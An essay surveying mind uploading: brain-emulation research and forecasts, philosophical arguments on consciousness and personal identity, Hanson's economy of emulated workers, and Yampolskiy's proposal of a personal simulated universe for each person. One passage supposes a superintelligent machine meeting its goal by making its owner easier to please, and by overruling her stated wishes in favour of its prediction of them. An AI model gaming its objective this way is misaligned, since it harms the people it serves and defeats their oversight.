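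Sandberg and Bostrom suggested a good test, which is to teach an animal something, scan its brain and see whether the emulation remembers it. Nobody has reported an emulation passing this test, even one of a worm.

The most detailed worm model, BAAIWorm (2024), covers 136 of the 300 neurons. It gives each one a realistic shape and 14 types of ion channel, the pores that control a cell's voltage. In a simulated body with 96 muscles, it zigzags towards food as a real worm does, but it can do little else. Another group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict brain activity for about 20 seconds. Extending this to about two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, by their figures.

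Work on fish has the opposite gap, because researchers can record activity in most of a transparent larva's brain but are still finishing the map. In 2025 Alexander Immer and colleagues trained a network on two hours of recordings from one fish, covering some 70,000 neurons. It predicted the next moment of activity quite well but did worse further ahead. The network is a simulation in the terms above, with no body and no model of how the fish reacts to what it sees.

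### When experts expect a human emulation

Brain emulation can reproduce a person only if their memories can be recovered from a dead brain. In 2025 Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues published a survey of 312 neuroscientists. About 70% agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in the pattern and strength of its connections, but respondents disagreed about which physical details matter. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that a preserved brain could in theory yield a successful emulation. The median estimates for when emulation would be achieved were around 2045 for the worm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for humans.

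The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* is more optimistic and puts human emulation a few decades away. One of the institute's scientists co-wrote the 2025 report, so its forecast is closer to the view of people who work on emulation, of whom there are fewer than 500 worldwide. Neither forecast is much use for predicting what would happen in a world with superintelligent machines, which might do a century of neuroscience in far less time.

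The forecasts also assume that emulation is possible. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap depends on scale separation, meaning that below some level of detail the fine workings of the brain stop mattering. A computer has such a level, since you can follow its ones and zeros and ignore the electrons, but turbulent water does not, because tiny swirls grow into large ones. If the brain is like turbulent water, nobody will be able to emulate it. In an informal poll, most people at the Oxford workshop expected emulation to require at least a model of when each neuron fires, and perhaps of the chemistry inside it.

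### Whether the software would feel anything

Sandberg and Bostrom's list of possible achievements ends with an emulation that has experiences and one that is the same person as the original. They included the last two for completeness but did not examine them, although these would matter most to someone deciding whether to upload.

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, argues that a good enough emulation would be conscious. Suppose surgeons replace the neurons of a man called Dave one at a time with circuits that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. His brain still sends the same signals, so his behaviour can't change. His experience might vanish suddenly, fade gradually or stay the same. Replacing a single neuron seems unlikely to switch his experience off. If it faded, Dave would at some stage see only grey but sincerely insist that the sunset was still red. Chalmers doubts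 that a man whose mind was otherwise working normally could be so wrong about his own experience, so he concludes that it would stay the same.

People can, however, be badly wrong about their own experience. Patients with Anton's syndrome have gone blind through brain damage but insist that they can see. Chalmers can answer that their reasoning is damaged too, whereas Dave's is intact. A deeper problem is that the example fixes Dave's behaviour in advance, so he would say the same things whatever happened to his experience, and what he says can't count as evidence about it.

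In an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Danaher contrasts Chalmers's view with that of the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci. Pigliucci thinks consciousness may depend on biology, as photosynthesis does. A computer can simulate photosynthesis perfectly without making any sugar. Chalmers agrees that a simulated storm isn't wet, but points out that a simulated computer really is a computer. He thinks consciousness is like computing in this respect because it depends on how the parts affect each other, not on what they are made of. He also says nobody knows how neurons produce consciousness, so not knowing how silicon could produce it is no reason to rule it out.

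The neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch raise a different doubt. Their integrated information theory says that consciousness depends on the physical network of causes and effects in a machine, whatever program it runs. An ordinary computer running a perfect emulation of your brain would have almost no consciousness, while chips wired together like neurons might have as much as you do. If they are right, Dave could remain conscious after a separate circuit replaced each of his neurons, but lose consciousness when someone moved the same pattern onto a standard server. Their theory is controversial, but it shows that Chalmers's example of replacement circuits doesn't by itself establish that software can be conscious.

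### Whether it would be you

Even a conscious upload might be somebody else. An identical twin with exactly your memories would still be another person, and if someone shot you, the twin's survival would be little comfort. Chalmers sets out an argument on each side. The pessimistic one starts from a scan that leaves Dave alive:

1. Dave gets up from the scanner, and the upload starts running elsewhere. Dave is still the man in the room, so the upload is not Dave.
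2. Killing Dave can't turn someone else into him.
3. So if the scan destroys Dave's brain, the upload is still not Dave.

The optimistic argument starts from gradual replacement, as in Moravec's story of the robot surgeon:

1. Dave survives if surgeons replace 1% of his brain with perfectly matched circuits.
2. If they do this every month for 100 months, he survives each time and ends up with no biological brain.
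3. It should make no difference in principle if they take hours, seconds or no time at all.
4. So Dave survives an instant upload.

At least one of the arguments must be wrong. An optimist can reply that when the original lives, Dave survives twice, as an amoeba might be said to when it divides. Or she can say that Dave is whichever later being continues his mind most closely. The upload is then Dave if the original dies and somebody else if he lives, so oddly, who the upload is depends on what happens to a body in another room.

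A pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages matter. Most people would say a ship was still the same ship if you replaced its planks one by one over many years, but if you burned it and built another from the plans, they would call the new one a replica. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual replacement and leans towards thinking they would survive a destructive scan, but he would hesitate to undergo one.

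Current technology is closer to the method he trusts less. Every existing map of a whole brain comes from a dead animal whose brain was cut into slices. Gradual replacement would need something like Kurzweil's nanobots, which nobody can build. A superintelligence might one day make gradual replacement possible, but the first people to upload would probably have to have their brains sliced with a microtome.

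Other philosophers are more pessimistic. When David Bourget and Chalmers surveyed the profession in 2020, about 54% of those who answered thought that replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation would kill them, and about 28% thought the person would survive.

### Parfit on what matters

Derek Parfit, an Oxford philosopher, argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters is that someone in the future has memories, intentions and character that continue one's own, even if that person is not strictly oneself. He imagined that surgeons divide his brain and put each half into a new body, and that both people wake up with his memories and character. If only one half had survived, he would have said that he had survived, since people do live with half a brain. But he can't be both of the people who wake up, because they are two different people, and he can't be just one of them,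 because neither is a better candidate than the other. Strictly speaking, then, he no longer exists. Parfit reasoned that this still can't be about as bad as death, since the only difference from the case in which he survives is that both transplants succeeded.

He applied this to a machine that scans a traveller on Earth and builds a replica on Mars. In one version, the scanner leaves the traveller alive but damages his heart, and he learns that he will die within days. Parfit thought that dying while the replica lived on was about as good as ordinary survival, though most people would be terrified in the traveller's place. He admitted that he found it hard to keep believing this view, but when he did, he found it liberating and worried less about his own death.

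In 1970, Bernard Williams gave a reason to resist this. Suppose someone tells you that you will be tortured tomorrow, but that a surgeon will first replace your memories with someone else's. You would probably still be afraid, and perhaps more so. This suggests you expect to go wherever your body goes, even without your mind. Parfit's and Williams's examples each seem convincing on their own, which may mean our intuitions are unreliable in cases so far from ordinary life.

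### Schneider on merging and uploading

The philosopher Susan Schneider objects to both uploading and merging in *Artificial You* (2019). She thinks it is a confusion to say, as enthusiasts often do, that the mind is the brain's software and so can move to another machine. A program is an abstract set of instructions, like an equation, and an equation can't feel pain or cause anything to happen. You could answer that the mind is a running program, but then it is a particular process in a particular brain, and it is no longer obvious that the process could move to another machine.

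She also points out that ordinary things move along a continuous path. To become an upload, you would have to leap from your skull to a computer, possibly on another continent, and the same file could go to ten computers at once. She and Joseph Corabi have argued that gradual replacement faces similar problems because it still moves the mind, only in small portions.

Schneider's objection to merging is relevant to the engineer from the first section. She uses the term patternism for the view that a person is a pattern of memories, habits and abilities. A powerful enhancement changes that pattern, and if it changes too much, the original person is gone and a cleverer one has taken her place. Patternists seldom say how much change is too much. If they are right about what a person is, Kurzweil's many small steps could kill the people who take them without their noticing.

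One reply is that a woman of fifty has very little in common with the five-year-old she once was, but nobody thinks the child died. This is a good defence of slow change, but a weaker defence of Kurzweil's 2024 version, in which the machine part could outweigh the brain from the first day.

Schneider proposes testing whether chips can support consciousness by temporarily replacing a small part of someone's brain with a chip and asking what she notices. If she reported that half her visual field had gone dark, that would be a warning. But if she reported no change, that would prove as little as Dave's word does, because a perfect replacement would make her say that everything was fine whether or not the chip supported consciousness.

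### Deciding whether to upload

| If this view is right | Gradual replacement | Destructive scan | A copy while you live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software can't be conscious | You lose consciousness, and nobody can tell | You die | You live; the copy feels nothing |
| You are your living brain | You die at some point | You die | You live; the copy is someone new |
| You are whatever best continues your mind | You survive | You survive | You live; the copy is someone new |
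| Parfit's view | About as good as surviving | About as good as surviving | You live, and if you die the copy preserves most of what matters |
| Schneider's view | Doubtful | You probably die | You live; the copy is someone else |

Someone who isn't sure which view is right has to weigh the risk against what she would give up. Suppose a healthy woman of forty expects forty more good years. If the chance that she would wake up as the upload is *p*, and the upload would live for *L* good years, uploading increases her expected good years only if *p* × *L* is more than 40. If we set *p* at 0.28, the share of philosophers who expect survival, *L* has to exceed 143 years. A patient with a month to live would need only about four months. This is why preserving the brain at death appeals to people who would never upload in good health.

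The same calculation can also justify almost anything. A company that promised a million years could persuade the healthy woman even if her chance of surviving were one in 20,000. In *Humanity's End* (2010), Nicholas Agar draws the opposite lesson from the uncertainty, arguing that if medicine can keep biological people alive and well for a very long time, they would gain little by uploading and might lose everything. His advice is sound for people with that alternative but is of little help to people who are dying.

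Copying yourself while you are still alive is the safest choice, but on most of these views it does not save you from death. Suppose the father had copied himself at sixty and died of a heart attack at seventy. The upload could still comfort his son, and might sincerely believe that it had escaped death, but the father dying in the hospital would have had no reason to feel less afraid unless he agreed with Parfit. During the ten years in between, two people would also have remembered the same wedding, and a court might have had to decide which of them owned the house.

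Chalmers expects that once people have friends and relatives who seem just the same after part of their brain has been replaced, few will believe that the process kills anyone. He is probably right about what people would come to believe. But an upload would say it had survived whether or not the original person had, so even a million such reports would add almost nothing to the evidence for survival.

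A destructive scan is irreversible. Someone who chooses one also, in effect, consents on behalf of every copy later made from the resulting file. Cheap copying could produce enough of them to form the economy of emulated workers that Robin Hanson has described.

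## Hanson's economy of emulated workers

Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, wanted to know what would happen to wages if an employer could copy a good worker as easily as a file. He sketched an answer in *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) and expanded it into a book, *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016). "Em" is his word for an emulated person. The book is a forecast, and he doesn't present its world as one to hope for. He assumes that engineers can emulate brains cheaply, then applies textbook economics, physics and sociology to predict how ems would live, from how they cool their cities to how they fall in love.

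Hanson puts the odds that his forecast is completely accurate below one in a thousand, according to Fitch's interview *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*. In the book he gave at least a 5% chance that his analysis would be a useful guide, or 30% if his main assumptions hold.

### What Hanson assumes

1. Within about a century, engineers can scan a human brain and run a working model of it cheaply. They can copy the model and run it at different speeds.
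2. Nobody understands the brain well enough to redesign the model. Engineers can make small adjustments but can't strip out whatever a job doesn't need.
3. Other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrive, so employers still want human minds.
4. Markets are competitive, regulation is light, and no world authority limits copying.

Hanson's forecast assumes that engineers can't freely redesign ems. If they could, ems would soon stop resembling people, and what economists know about people would no longer apply. Bayesian Investor's review *The Age of Em* (2016) found this assumption the most uncertain part, because it requires human-level intelligence to stay hard to understand even after people can copy it.

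Hanson based his view of AI partly on asking researchers with at least twenty years' experience how far their field had moved towards human abilities in that time. In a talk also called *The Age of Em*, he said that they typically answered 5 to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, going the whole way to human abilities would take two to four centuries. He argued in 1994 that a national ban on copying would only delay the change, because some other country would allow it.

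### How copying lowers wages

Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy would start from scratch. Hanson thinks she might agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living, which depends on whether it could earn more than it needs. The copy could also borrow the money for its hardware and repay it from its wages.

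Suppose, using invented numbers, that clients spend $10 billion a year on contract lawyers whatever the price, and 100,000 lawyers share it. Running an em lawyer at human speed costs $5,000 a year for hardware, power and cooling, and the em wants another $1,000 a year for comforts.

| Number of lawyers | Yearly wage | Left after running costs |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $100,000 | $95,000 |
| 500,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
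| 1,000,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| 1,670,000 | about $6,000 | about $1,000 |

Copying stops when the wage reaches $6,000. A biological lawyer who needs $30,000 for food and rent has to leave the profession much earlier, once there are more than 333,000 lawyers. If clients bought much more legal work as it got cheaper, there would be more copies, but the wage would still fall to $6,000.

The lawyer can't prevent this by holding out for $50,000, because another lawyer who would accept $6,000 can supply all the copies that clients want. Hanson's argument therefore requires only a few people in each trade who are willing to work for low wages. He expects that by the time 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs, almost all wages will have fallen to at most about four times the cost of running an em. Most wages would go to copies of the 1,000 most productive originals, who would be about as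 exceptional as today's heads of state and Olympic champions. Training would cost almost nothing per worker, since a firm could spend a million dollars teaching one em and then make a million copies.

The economy as a whole would boom because factories could produce ems as fast as they produce other equipment, whereas people take twenty years to raise. Hanson estimates that output would double every few weeks.

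### Waiting for a human to answer

The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, so a fast em costs about the same per hour of thought as a slow one. Hanson expects a typical working em to run about 1,000 times faster than a human. If a person took one second to answer a question, the em would wait about 17 minutes of its own time. A ten-minute phone call would last about a week for the em, and waiting while the person slept for eight hours would take about eleven months.

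The em could slow down to human speed for the call, which would then feel like ten minutes and cost no more than any other ten minutes of its life. But its colleagues would live through a week in the meantime. Firms would probably leave human customers to ems that always run slowly. Hanson expects managers, who would make the decisions, to be among the fast ems, so people would seldom speak to anyone with much authority.

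Distance would matter again too, because a signal at the speed of light takes nearly a fifteenth of a second to travel halfway round the Earth, a delay that a fast em would experience as more than a minute. Hanson calculates that ems at this speed have to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. They would crowd into a few hot, dense cities, with cooling pipes filling about half the space.

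In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that ems would fit a career of a century or more into the time the economy takes to double. An em running at 1,000 times human speed would experience a century in 36.5 days. If the town council from the first section met monthly, the em would experience 83 years between meetings. Hanson roughly estimates that the whole em era would last a year or two by human clocks, and a parliament could take that long to draft one law.

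### Spurs, clans and slow retirement

An em with ten jobs to do one morning can make ten copies of itself, which Hanson calls spurs. Each spur starts work fresh, often finishes within an hour of its own time, and then ends or retires, so whatever it learned on the job is lost. Spurs would do most of the work, and Hanson estimates that they would cut costs by a factor of two or three, since nobody has to pay for their leisure or sleep.

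Ems can also use spurs to keep secrets. Suppose one em wants to convince another that a deal is sound without revealing why. Each sends a spur into a sealed computer, where the two can talk freely. The computer outputs only one bit, yes or no, and the spurs are then erased along with everything they know.

Many people would call this death. Hanson expects ems to regard it as a part of their lives they choose not to remember, and in 1994 he compared it to being too drunk at a party to recall what happened. Ems who felt this way could take jobs that others refused, so they would become more common. The comparison suits the em who made the spur and carries on, but it is less comforting for a spur that discovers something during its hour that it would like to remember.

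All the copies of one original form a clan, known by a single name such as John. Hanson thinks clan members would trust each other more than family members do, and would borrow, negotiate and accept legal liability together. An em would mostly work in a team whose members started together and would end or retire together.

After a few centuries of experience, an em's mind would become too inflexible to compete, and it would retire by running more slowly. In the lawyer example, an em running at a thousandth of human speed would cost $5 a year. But it would take a thousand calendar years to experience one year, so it would still pay $5,000 for each year of experience. Slowing down mainly lets it wait for computers to become cheaper, if its civilisation lasts that long.

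Ems who still worked would do so for perhaps twelve hours of their day and spend their leisure in spectacularly comfortable and beautiful virtual surroundings. They would feel hunger, illness or pain only if someone caused it. Danaher's players also live in beautiful simulations, but they have time to enjoy them because machines do the work, a role that ems fill in Hanson's world.

### People who live on investments

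Biological people couldn't earn wages in this economy, so they would live on what they owned. If the economy doubled every month and investments kept pace, $1,000 would grow to about $4 million in a year, but someone with no savings would still have nothing. Hanson advises people to diversify away from wages early, perhaps by selling a share of their future earnings. In 1994 he also proposed that governments tax uploads instead of banning them and give the money to those who lose out, though he admitted that politicians often fail to find such deals.

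Hanson expects humans' total wealth to rise quickly while their share of the world's wealth falls. Emulated workers, or "ems", would feel grateful to humans but would not respect them. He thinks ems might leave humans and their property alone, much as workers today rarely kill or rob retired people.

Hanson's 1994 essay argues that short people don't rise up and kill tall people because they have tall friends and because they might be the next victims. But he added that violence is more common between groups that live apart. Humans and fast ems would live in different places and at such different speeds that friendship would be very difficult, so by his own reasoning this protection for humans looks weak.

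### Who can refuse

A person considering a scan has the most power in this arrangement if employers badly want her skills. She could ask for a say over how many copies they make and what work the copies do. But the first scans would destroy the brain, so she couldn't change her mind afterwards. Each protection she won would also make her copies less attractive to employers than those of someone who had asked for less. Thieves could also make millions more copies from a single stolen one.

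A copy that wakes up to work would probably pass both Frankfurt's and Christman's tests. It likes working, approves of liking it, and remembers how it came to be that way, and nobody tampered with it. Employers in Hanson's economy don't need to alter anyone's desires, because they only choose whose desires to copy. An inspector interviewing the workers one at a time would find nothing wrong, even though employers had, in effect, picked the whole population for its willingness to work.

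The copy has little bargaining power, because its replacement would be another copy of the same em. It could retire if it had saved enough, and Hanson expects most ems to have a right to suicide. The biological investor has far more options and may be very rich, but she has far less influence because fast ems would settle most public questions before she had heard of them.

### Whether consent binds the copy

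Suppose the lawyer signs an agreement on Friday under which a lender pays for a copy, and the copy practises contract law until it has paid for its hardware. On Monday, the original and the copy both remember signing, but the copy has the debt and none of the life the lawyer had built, because the house, the husband and the job stay with the original.

One argument for holding the copy to the agreement is that it remembers weighing the terms and accepting them, and nobody deceived it. People keep promises they made years ago, even though they have changed far more since then than a copy changes in its first second. If Parfit is right, the lawyer also had as much reason to care about the copy's future as about her own, so she was not bargaining away a stranger's time.

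On other views, the copy is a new person. The lawyer then signed for someone else, as a parent might for a child, and no decent court would make a child work off a loan that had paid for its birth. Hanson's test, whether the copy would find its life worth living, doesn't settle whether the agreement should bind the copy, because a life can be worth living and still include obligations that nobody should enforce.

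Even if the copy is the same person as the original, the law limits what people can sign away. Courts may award damages against someone who breaks an employment contract but rarely force her to keep working. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody can validly sell himself into slavery, because freedom doesn't include the freedom to give it up. By these standards, the copy might owe damages for refusing to work but couldn't be forced to do it. This protection would be little use to an em whose wages barely covered its hardware, since it would stop running soon after it stopped earning.

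Copying also lets an employer manufacture consent. Hanson noted in 1994 that someone could rerun experiments on an upload from identical starting points. An employer could try a thousand versions of an offer on copies of the lawyer and use the one they accepted most often. If a copy regretted the job after a year, the employer could end that copy and start another from Friday's file. The workers still running would all have agreed sincerely, but they would not have had time to reconsider.

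Hanson points out that ems could watch older copies of themselves in the same job, so they would know better than any human recruit how it was likely to turn out. Their consent would be much better informed, provided the older copies could speak freely. An em would also need a continuing veto over new copies of itself, including those made from its old files. Hanson thinks ems with a veto would feel that their existence was more their own.

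Hanson doesn't rule out slavery but thinks low wages would remove most of the profit from it. In the lawyer example, an owner who paid only the running costs would save $1,000 a year per em. Across a million ems, that is still $1 billion a year, and if wages settled at four times the running cost, the saving would be $15,000 per em. Hanson warned in 1994 that pirates might torture millions of stolen copies into working. In a discussion of digital minds on Overcoming Bias, one participant insisted that cleaning houses for subsistence wages is not slavery. That is true if the cleaner can leave, but an em that leaves has to find another computer to run on.

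### Toil, docility and Hanson's replies

Nick Bostrom, who wrote the emulation roadmap with Sandberg, considered an economy like this in *Superintelligence* (2014). He worried that employers would copy the most docile and hard-working minds, and that the most productive state of mind might not be a happy one. He asked readers to imagine running on a steep treadmill with 49 years until their next break, which would also be their death. He thought competition might eventually replace whole minds with efficient parts that felt nothing, leaving a rich and busy world that he compared to "a Disneyland without children".

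The blogger who writes as Socrates complained in a 2016 review, titled *The Age of Em*, that Hanson had described an "efficiency utopia" whose inhabitants live to work. Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2016) that the book assumed ems are as human as anyone else. Caplan argued that if Hanson were undecided on this question, about half the book would concern biological humans, instead of roughly 2%. When Caplan said that the prospect horrified him, Hanson replied on Econlib that the horror would make sense only to people who shared Caplan's "strange conviction" about which creatures count.

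Hanson has several answers to the charge that ems would live badly:

- Most humans before the industrial era, and nearly all animals, have lived near subsistence. Ems would be poor in this sense but spared hunger, sickness and exhaustion.
- Productive people tend to be happier, so a world that selects for productivity should contain many lives that their owners find worth living.
- Brains are too complicated for anyone to remove large human capacities. He does expect weaker inclinations towards art, sex and parenting.
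- Our ancestors would have found us strange too. He asks readers to try to see the world as ems would before disowning them.

Hanson's point about poverty is good, since a low wage matters less to someone who can't starve slowly or fall ill. His point about happiness is weaker, because productive people today usually have evenings, savings and some choice of employer, and their happiness may depend on these. The ems' own reports of contentment would be poor evidence, since Hanson predicts that they would flatter their bosses more than people do now and criticise them less.

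Hanson's reply about complicated brains depends on his assumption that nobody can redesign an em. The brain's complexity would protect ems from Bostrom's worst outcome only until somebody could redesign them, and Hanson doesn't claim to forecast what happens after that.

### AI without emulation

In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, a later post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson raised his estimate of the chance that the book would be a useful guide from at least 5% to 80%. He argued that old technologies survive when the tasks are varied enough, as walking has survived cars. Human brains are stuck with old hardware, but ems would run on the same computers as other AI, so he thought they could win back many jobs that biological people had lost. The book would remain relevant, he argued, even if ems earned only 10% of the world's income. He called it "pretty crazy" to expect one team to invent a general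 AI that suddenly did nearly everything better.

Hanson offered to bet on this claim, but it covers only a period after ems become as cheap as human workers, so no advance in AI could refute it before the first em exists. He also did not specify how long the period would last or how much of the world's income ems would have to earn.

In 2024, after language models had become capable, Hanson still believed that ems would arrive before other cheap human-level AI, according to a footnote to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* The article itself argues that this is unlikely, because research detailed enough to copy a brain would probably show engineers how to build something brain-like first. Hanson is less definite in a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, where he says that AI will probably cause the next economic transition, "perhaps in the form of brain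 emulations, but perhaps also in more alien forms". The Foresight Institute, a technology charity, recorded him speaking about ems again in *The Age of EM* (Hanson, 2026).

The evidence since 2016 counts heavily against Hanson's assumption that other AI will be less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrive. AI can already do some research-level work, while human emulation may still be a century away. The philosopher Saad (2025) also calls progress towards detailed brain emulation modest compared with progress in AI. Bayesian Investor had already called the claim that AI wasn't accelerating one of the book's weakest. Hanson was right to doubt a sudden leap, but progress has been much faster than the 5 to 10% every twenty years that his veterans estimated. A superintelligence would leave ems very little to do, except where customers insisted on a human mind.

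However, his argument about wages applies to any software that can do a person's job and be copied for the price of the hardware, not only to emulated brains. One reader of his blog commented that the exact mechanism probably won't happen, but that its economics often come to mind when imagining abundant language models. If such software did most jobs, biological people would still have to live on investments or public support. But the new workers would not be copies of people, so Hanson could no longer reassure his critics that the world's new inhabitants remembered being human.

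## A virtual world for each person

Hanson's ems would relax in beautiful simulations but spend most of their lives working. In *Personal Universes*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) proposes that superintelligent machines give each person a simulated universe, with no need to work, and keep adjusting it to what that person wants. People could live there as uploads, or keep their bodies and have robots look after those.

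Yampolskiy proposes individual virtual worlds as a way to avoid a problem in AI safety. Engineers who want a superintelligence to serve humanity have to find out what each person values, combine the answers, and build a machine that acts on the result. He assumes that somebody has learned how to find out people's values, and he sets aside how to build the machine. But he thinks combining the values may be impossible, because any combination will sacrifice some people's interests. Even majority voting can fail to pick a plan, because one majority can prefer plan A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A.

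### Many problems of one

Suppose Rosa wants to live in a farming valley with no machine more complicated than a plough, and Idris wants a city full of flying cars. On a scale of one to ten, Rosa gives the valley 10 and the city 1, Idris does the reverse, and both give 4 to a suburb with a few flying cars. If a machine adds up the scores, the valley and the city tie on 11 and the suburb gets 8. If it protects whoever is worse off, it chooses the suburb. To choose between these rules, someone has to decide how much Rosa's loss counts against Idris's gain.

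A machine that designs one world *w* for everyone must compromise between people's ratings of it, u₁(w), u₂(w), u₃(w) and so on. Yampolskiy's machine designs a separate world for each person, so it can maximize u₁(w₁), u₂(w₂) and the rest without trading one person's rating against another's. Rosa gets the valley, Idris gets the city, and both rate their worlds 10.

This works only if Rosa's rating depends solely on her own world. Yampolskiy claims his solution is better for everyone except people who want others to have fewer of their wishes met. But most people care what happens to others, and usually not out of spite.

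### Wanting someone's real company

Now suppose Rosa and Idris are married, and each would lose 7 points by living without the other. Separate worlds are then worth only 3 points to each of them, so they would do better living together in the suburb, even though they disagree about flying cars.

Yampolskiy allows two people to share a universe if they accept a common set of values, though it will suit each of them less well. He recommends giving them a "divorce" option, which protects them both but also affects who gets their way. If Idris would lose only two points by leaving, he could demand a great many flying cars in the suburb by threatening to go back to his city, which is worth 8 to him alone.

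The machine could instead give Rosa an imitation Idris who loves ploughing. If she knew he was an imitation, she might not want him. Yampolskiy thinks it would probably be best for people to forget they are in a simulation, because otherwise they might feel that nothing outside their own minds is real. If Rosa forgot, she would be happy with her husband, but she would have lost what she asked for and couldn't complain about it.

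### The other inhabitants

Yampolskiy describes the other people in these universes as characters in a video game, or as philosophical zombies, which behave like people but feel nothing. Nobody knows how to make sure that they would feel nothing. A machine might play all of Rosa's neighbours as an actor plays Hamlet, without anyone feeling Hamlet's grief. But if it had to imitate Idris so well that his wife noticed no difference for forty years, the easiest way might be to run something very like his mind, which might have feelings too.

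If the neighbours are conscious, Rosa's valley has the problem of many agents again, and it is worse because one of them has all the power. Yampolskiy says a user could be a king or a villain. He also suggests an "undo button" for experiences people regret. If Rosa used it to take back an unkind remark, she might also erase what her neighbours experienced that afternoon. The machine could avoid conflict by creating neighbours who like serving her, but it would then be selecting them for their willingness, as Hanson's employers do.

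*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers to imagine working for a company whose largest AI model had subjective experience. Of the 179 who considered a version without safeguards, 56% opposed the project, compared with 20% of the 178 in the control group. Safeguards for the villagers would require someone to inspect Rosa's valley, whereas Yampolskiy hopes that what happens in a personal universe will remain private.

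### Wishes that change

A personal universe would adapt as its owner's values changed. If Rosa grew tired of the valley at sixty and wanted to go to sea, the machine could supply an ocean. The case is harder if living in the valley has changed her. A machine that aims to satisfy her can improve her world or make her easier to please, and the second may take less effort.

Yampolskiy assumes a machine that wouldn't cheat in this way. He still wants to measure how well each universe serves its owner. He suggests asking people while they are inside, after they have watched a recording of themselves from outside, and after they have tried other universes. These are sensible checks, but people who have forgotten that they are in a simulation can't take part in the last two without being told that they are in one.

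He would have the machine follow a person's "coherent extrapolated volition", the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. This could save Rosa from a foolish wish, but it would also let the machine overrule what she said in favour of what it predicted a wiser Rosa would say, and only the machine could check that prediction.

The alternative is to word wishes very carefully. Yampolskiy quotes a request for immortality from the Open-Source Wish Project, a defunct attempt to write wishes that nobody could misread. The request specifies how fast the wisher's injuries must heal and what she must say five times without interruption to become younger or die. He admits that even this wording is far from foolproof.

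### Dividing the computers

Separate virtual universes would still run on shared hardware. Yampolskiy cites an estimate by Bostrom that the energy in our supercluster of galaxies could support trillions of simulated universes, but the machine would have to decide how much of these resources each person got.

Suppose each person's share of the computers can run 100 human minds at normal speed. If Idris is an upload and wants conscious neighbours, his city can hold 100 people, including him. If he wants to live 50 times faster, his neighbours have to run at that speed too, so he can have only one neighbour. If he has kept his body, his own mind uses none of his share, but he can't speed it up.

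Copying makes it even harder to divide computing power fairly. Yampolskiy suggests that uploads from different points in a person's life could each have their own universe. If every copy gets a full share, someone who makes nine copies of himself ends up with ten shares between them. If copies have to split one share, each new copy leaves less for the others. People would disagree about which rule is right, and they couldn't each follow their own because they all share the same computers.

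### Nozick's machine and the people who refuse it

A private universe whose owner has forgotten how she got there closely resembles the experience machine in the first section. In Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974), you float in a tank while neuropsychologists stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. He thought people would refuse to enter the tank because they want to do things, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in contact with a reality that people didn't make.

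Many philosophers took this as a decisive argument against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it. In PhilPapers' 2020 *Survey Results*, 77% of 1,642 philosophers said they would not enter the machine or leaned against it, and 13% said they would or leaned towards it.

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that people were just attached to the life they had. Psychologists call an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are status quo bias. In a 2010 paper, De Brigard reversed the question by asking students to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along and could now leave. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, some were told nothing about their real lives, some that they were in a maximum-security prison, and others that they were rich artists in Monaco.

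| Experimenter | Choice | People asked | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Enter Nozick's machine | 79 students | 16% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or wake in prison | 24 students | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or wake in Monaco | 24 students | 50% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or wake in an unknown life | 24 students | 46% |
| Weijers | Advise a stranger who has lived half his life in each | about 80 students | 55% |
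| Rowland | The same, with equal happiness in each | 81 people online | 10% |
| Weijers | Enter a machine that serves one person | 140 people online | 42% |
| Weijers | The same, after family and friends have entered their own | 101 people online | 68% |

De Brigard's groups were so small that one student changed the result by four percentage points, and none of them answered Nozick's original question. His version also has its own bias, because it makes the machine the status quo. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, the New Zealand philosopher Dan Weijers (2013) tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger called Boris, who has already spent half his life in a machine and enjoyed himself much more there. A small majority thought Boris should choose the machine.

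But that might only show that people value both pleasure and reality, and that a large gain in one can outweigh the other. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, made Boris equally happy in both lives, and 73 of 81 people chose the real life for him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* considers the study badly flawed because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. But participants explained their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. The result is good evidence that most people give reality some weight, though they may partly have been judging which life was more admirable.

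According to the encyclopedia, Guido Löhr found that philosophers were only slightly more consistent than other people across different versions of the experience machine story. He also reports in *The experience machine and the expertise defense* that some people who refuse the machine for themselves would advise a stranger to enter it.

The experiments most relevant to Yampolskiy are the last two in the table. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, describes a machine that serves one person. She meets no real people in it but has the company of "enhanced versions" of her favourites. The share of participants who would enter rose from 42% to 68% if their families and friends had already left for machines of their own. Weijers concludes that people matter more to us than reality does.

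The same figures suggest that people could end up in private worlds that most of them didn't want. While everyone else is outside, 58% would rather stay there too. But each person who leaves gives those who remain another reason to go, and once everyone they love has gone, only 32% would stay. A right to choose for yourself wouldn't prevent this. However, a survey can't show that it would happen, and people who missed their families might visit each other's worlds, as Yampolskiy allows.

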